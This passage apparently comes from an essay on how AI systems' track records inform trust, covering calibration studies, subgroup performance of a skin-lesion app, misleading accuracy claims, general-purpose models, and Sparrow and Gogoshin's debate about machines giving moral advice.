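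It is less clear that reading a system's track record works as well as watching it build up. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed influenced whether they accepted a system's answers more than its stated confidence did. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only a system's confidence, predicted whether it was right, and got immediate feedback. They learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence, and even for a system that was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was high.

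A skin-lesion app could train new users by showing them a few dozen old cases, asking them to guess whether the app was right, and then giving the laboratory result. That would take time, and the developer would have to choose a typical mix of cases. If half of the practice cases were melanomas, users would learn to take the app's warnings far too seriously.

General warnings are easier to provide but seem to help less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a language model advised 400 people. A permanent disclaimer and highlighted uncertain words each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions. But they generally did not help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and some participants became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

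Showing users more realistic numbers does not guarantee better judgment either. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people's own probability estimates became more realistic only in the group that saw the AI system's less realistic estimates. Researchers therefore have to check both whether the stated record is true and what users come to believe.

### Which cases count as similar

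A patient needs to know how well the system performs on people like her, and an overall figure can hide that. Suppose 5 of the 100 melanomas in a test were on dark skin, and the system caught 2 of those and 88 of the other 95. It caught 90% of the melanomas overall, but only 40% of those on dark skin. With just five cases, the true rate for dark skin could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. An honest explanation for a patient with dark skin would be that nobody yet knows how well the system works for her.

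Dividing patients by age, skin type and body part makes the track record more relevant to each patient, but each figure is then based on fewer cases. Developers can collect more data for groups they have neglected, but not for every combination.

The value of a track record also depends on the alternatives. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes Alex London's view that, to secure trust, a system's accuracy "relative to viable alternatives must be a central concern". An app that misses 10% of melanomas may be a poor substitute for seeing a dermatologist next week, but it may be better than nothing for someone who cannot see a doctor for months.

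The paper also discusses the objection that a good record justifies only reliance, not trust. On some philosophical accounts, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill, and software has none. Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trust does not require goodwill. But even a patient who wants only accuracy from the app has to count on the company to report that accuracy honestly.

### Records as marketing

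Companies can choose flattering measures. A program that called every lesion harmless would be right about 1,980 of the 2,000 patients in the general practice, so its developer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy even though the program would miss every melanoma. A large training set also impresses people but is weak evidence of quality, since 20,000 photographs from one clinic may prepare a system less well than 5,000 from many clinics.

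A developer can also test several versions on several collections of images and publish only the best result. Publishing both missed melanomas and false alarms prevents the simplest tricks, but an outsider must choose the test cases to prevent selective publication. Readers should learn who paid for the test. Anik and Bunt removed information about funding because participants found it unhelpful, so disclosing only what people ask for may not be enough to protect them.

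Records can also go out of date. This can happen more suddenly with an app than with a doctor, because a developer can replace the app's network overnight and leave the old test results on its website. A biographical account should therefore include the version each result applies to and whether anyone has tested the current one.

### Models with no narrow field

A general-purpose language model has no equivalent of the 2,000 patients, because people can ask it about almost anything. Its developers publish scores on many tests, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what a score of 85% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, would mean to an everyday user. The paper recommends simple summaries of how a model is likely to perform.

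Users also have to guess from a few answers how a model will do on other tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more mistakes. Whether the mistakes were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to. With a human colleague, a mistake on an easy task would normally be more worrying than one on a hard task.

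A developer could compile separate records for common uses, such as checking whether two medicines are safe together, and display the relevant one with each answer. For other questions, the product would display a notice that nobody has measured its performance on them. The software would have to recognise which record applies, and it might mistake an untested question, such as one about a medicine for a pregnant patient, for one the developer had tested. The developer should write these statements from test results, because statements the model made up as it went along would have the same weaknesses as its other descriptions of itself.

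### Contesting a single decision

A system's average performance can justify a policy of using it, but can't show that it treated a particular person correctly. If the credit agency in the Austrian case had told CK that 90% of the people with her score failed to pay their bills, she still would not have known whether it had the right address for her. The Court of Justice required an explanation of how the agency had used her data, which a biographical account does not provide. For a reliabilist, a good enough record may justify the phone operator in believing the score, but CK needs a way to show that she is an exception.

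The account could give her one useful argument, that the agency had never tested its method on people like her. A participant in Anik and Bunt's study imagined being an Indian applicant rejected by a university, then discovering that only 1% of the training data came from Indians. That would be a good reason to ask a person to review the application, though it would not prove the decision wrong. Six of the 27 participants thought information about the data was not enough to judge fairness, and three of them wanted to know which factors had influenced the decision.

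### Moral advice without an answer key

All these records depend on someone finding out the right answer. A laboratory can test whether a mole is cancerous, but there is no agreed test for moral questions, such as whether a son should let his father die.

*Why machines cannot be moral*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021), describes a thought experiment in which Adam must decide whether doctors should do everything they can for his father, Zack, who is in a coma after a car accident. If they do, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they do not, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, which predicts very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

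Sparrow expects readers to find Adam's behaviour shallow. They would not think this of someone who used an app to calculate mortgage payments, or who followed a good mechanic's advice about a car. Drawing on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, he explains the difference as follows:

1. Mathematical and engineering problems are impersonal. Anyone with the right skills could solve them, so all that matters about an adviser is reliability.
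2. A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Adam remains responsible for the decision, and any remorse will be his, whoever advised him.
3. The weight of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's life and character. Some people's words carry authority because of what they have lived through and how seriously they speak.
4. A machine has no such life, and no face or body that could express whether it understands what is at stake. It therefore has no moral authority, and its advice is worth no more than a book's.

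Sparrow argues that reliability is the wrong measure of moral advice, though he accepts that people can seek such advice and does not think morality is just a matter of opinion. The app's developer could truthfully report that it agrees with a panel of ethicists 95% of the time, but that figure measures only agreement, and the panel could be wrong. He holds that a moral adviser needs a biography in the ordinary sense of the word, and that an account of training and tests cannot replace one.

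Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies with a different version of the story. An AI system called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam has to decide quickly and is so distressed that he considers tossing a coin. Nobody knew his father better than Adam did or knows Adam better than Hal does, so he asks Hal which choice fits his values and his father's. Gogoshin thinks few people would criticise Adam for asking Hal, since he still accepts responsibility for the decision.

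Gogoshin also questions whether advice needs an adviser with moral authority. Sparrow remarks that words that are profound when spoken by a wise person can be banal on a tea towel. But someone might read the tea towel, think about its message and decide to live by it without knowing who wrote it.

Unlike the app, Hal could have a relevant track record, because Adam can check how often it has correctly predicted his choices. But that record only measures how well Hal predicts what Adam would do, which may not be what he should do. If he has always put off painful decisions, Hal might predict that he will put off this one too. Gogoshin accepts that Hal may have no values of its own, and that a good adviser should also raise considerations the person has missed.

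Sparrow's contrast between authority and reliability is not complete either, because the life that gives someone moral authority includes the choices they have made. People who look for a wise adviser are therefore partly judging a record, but they cannot score that record as a percentage without first agreeing which choices were right.

Sparrow points out that many of the questions Adam has to ask are factual, such as what his father's life would be like if he survived. A hospital's AI system could give Adam a biographical account of its prognosis, including how many similar patients it had assessed and how often it had been right. If it also advised him on whether to continue treatment, it could truthfully add only whose opinions it had learned to predict.
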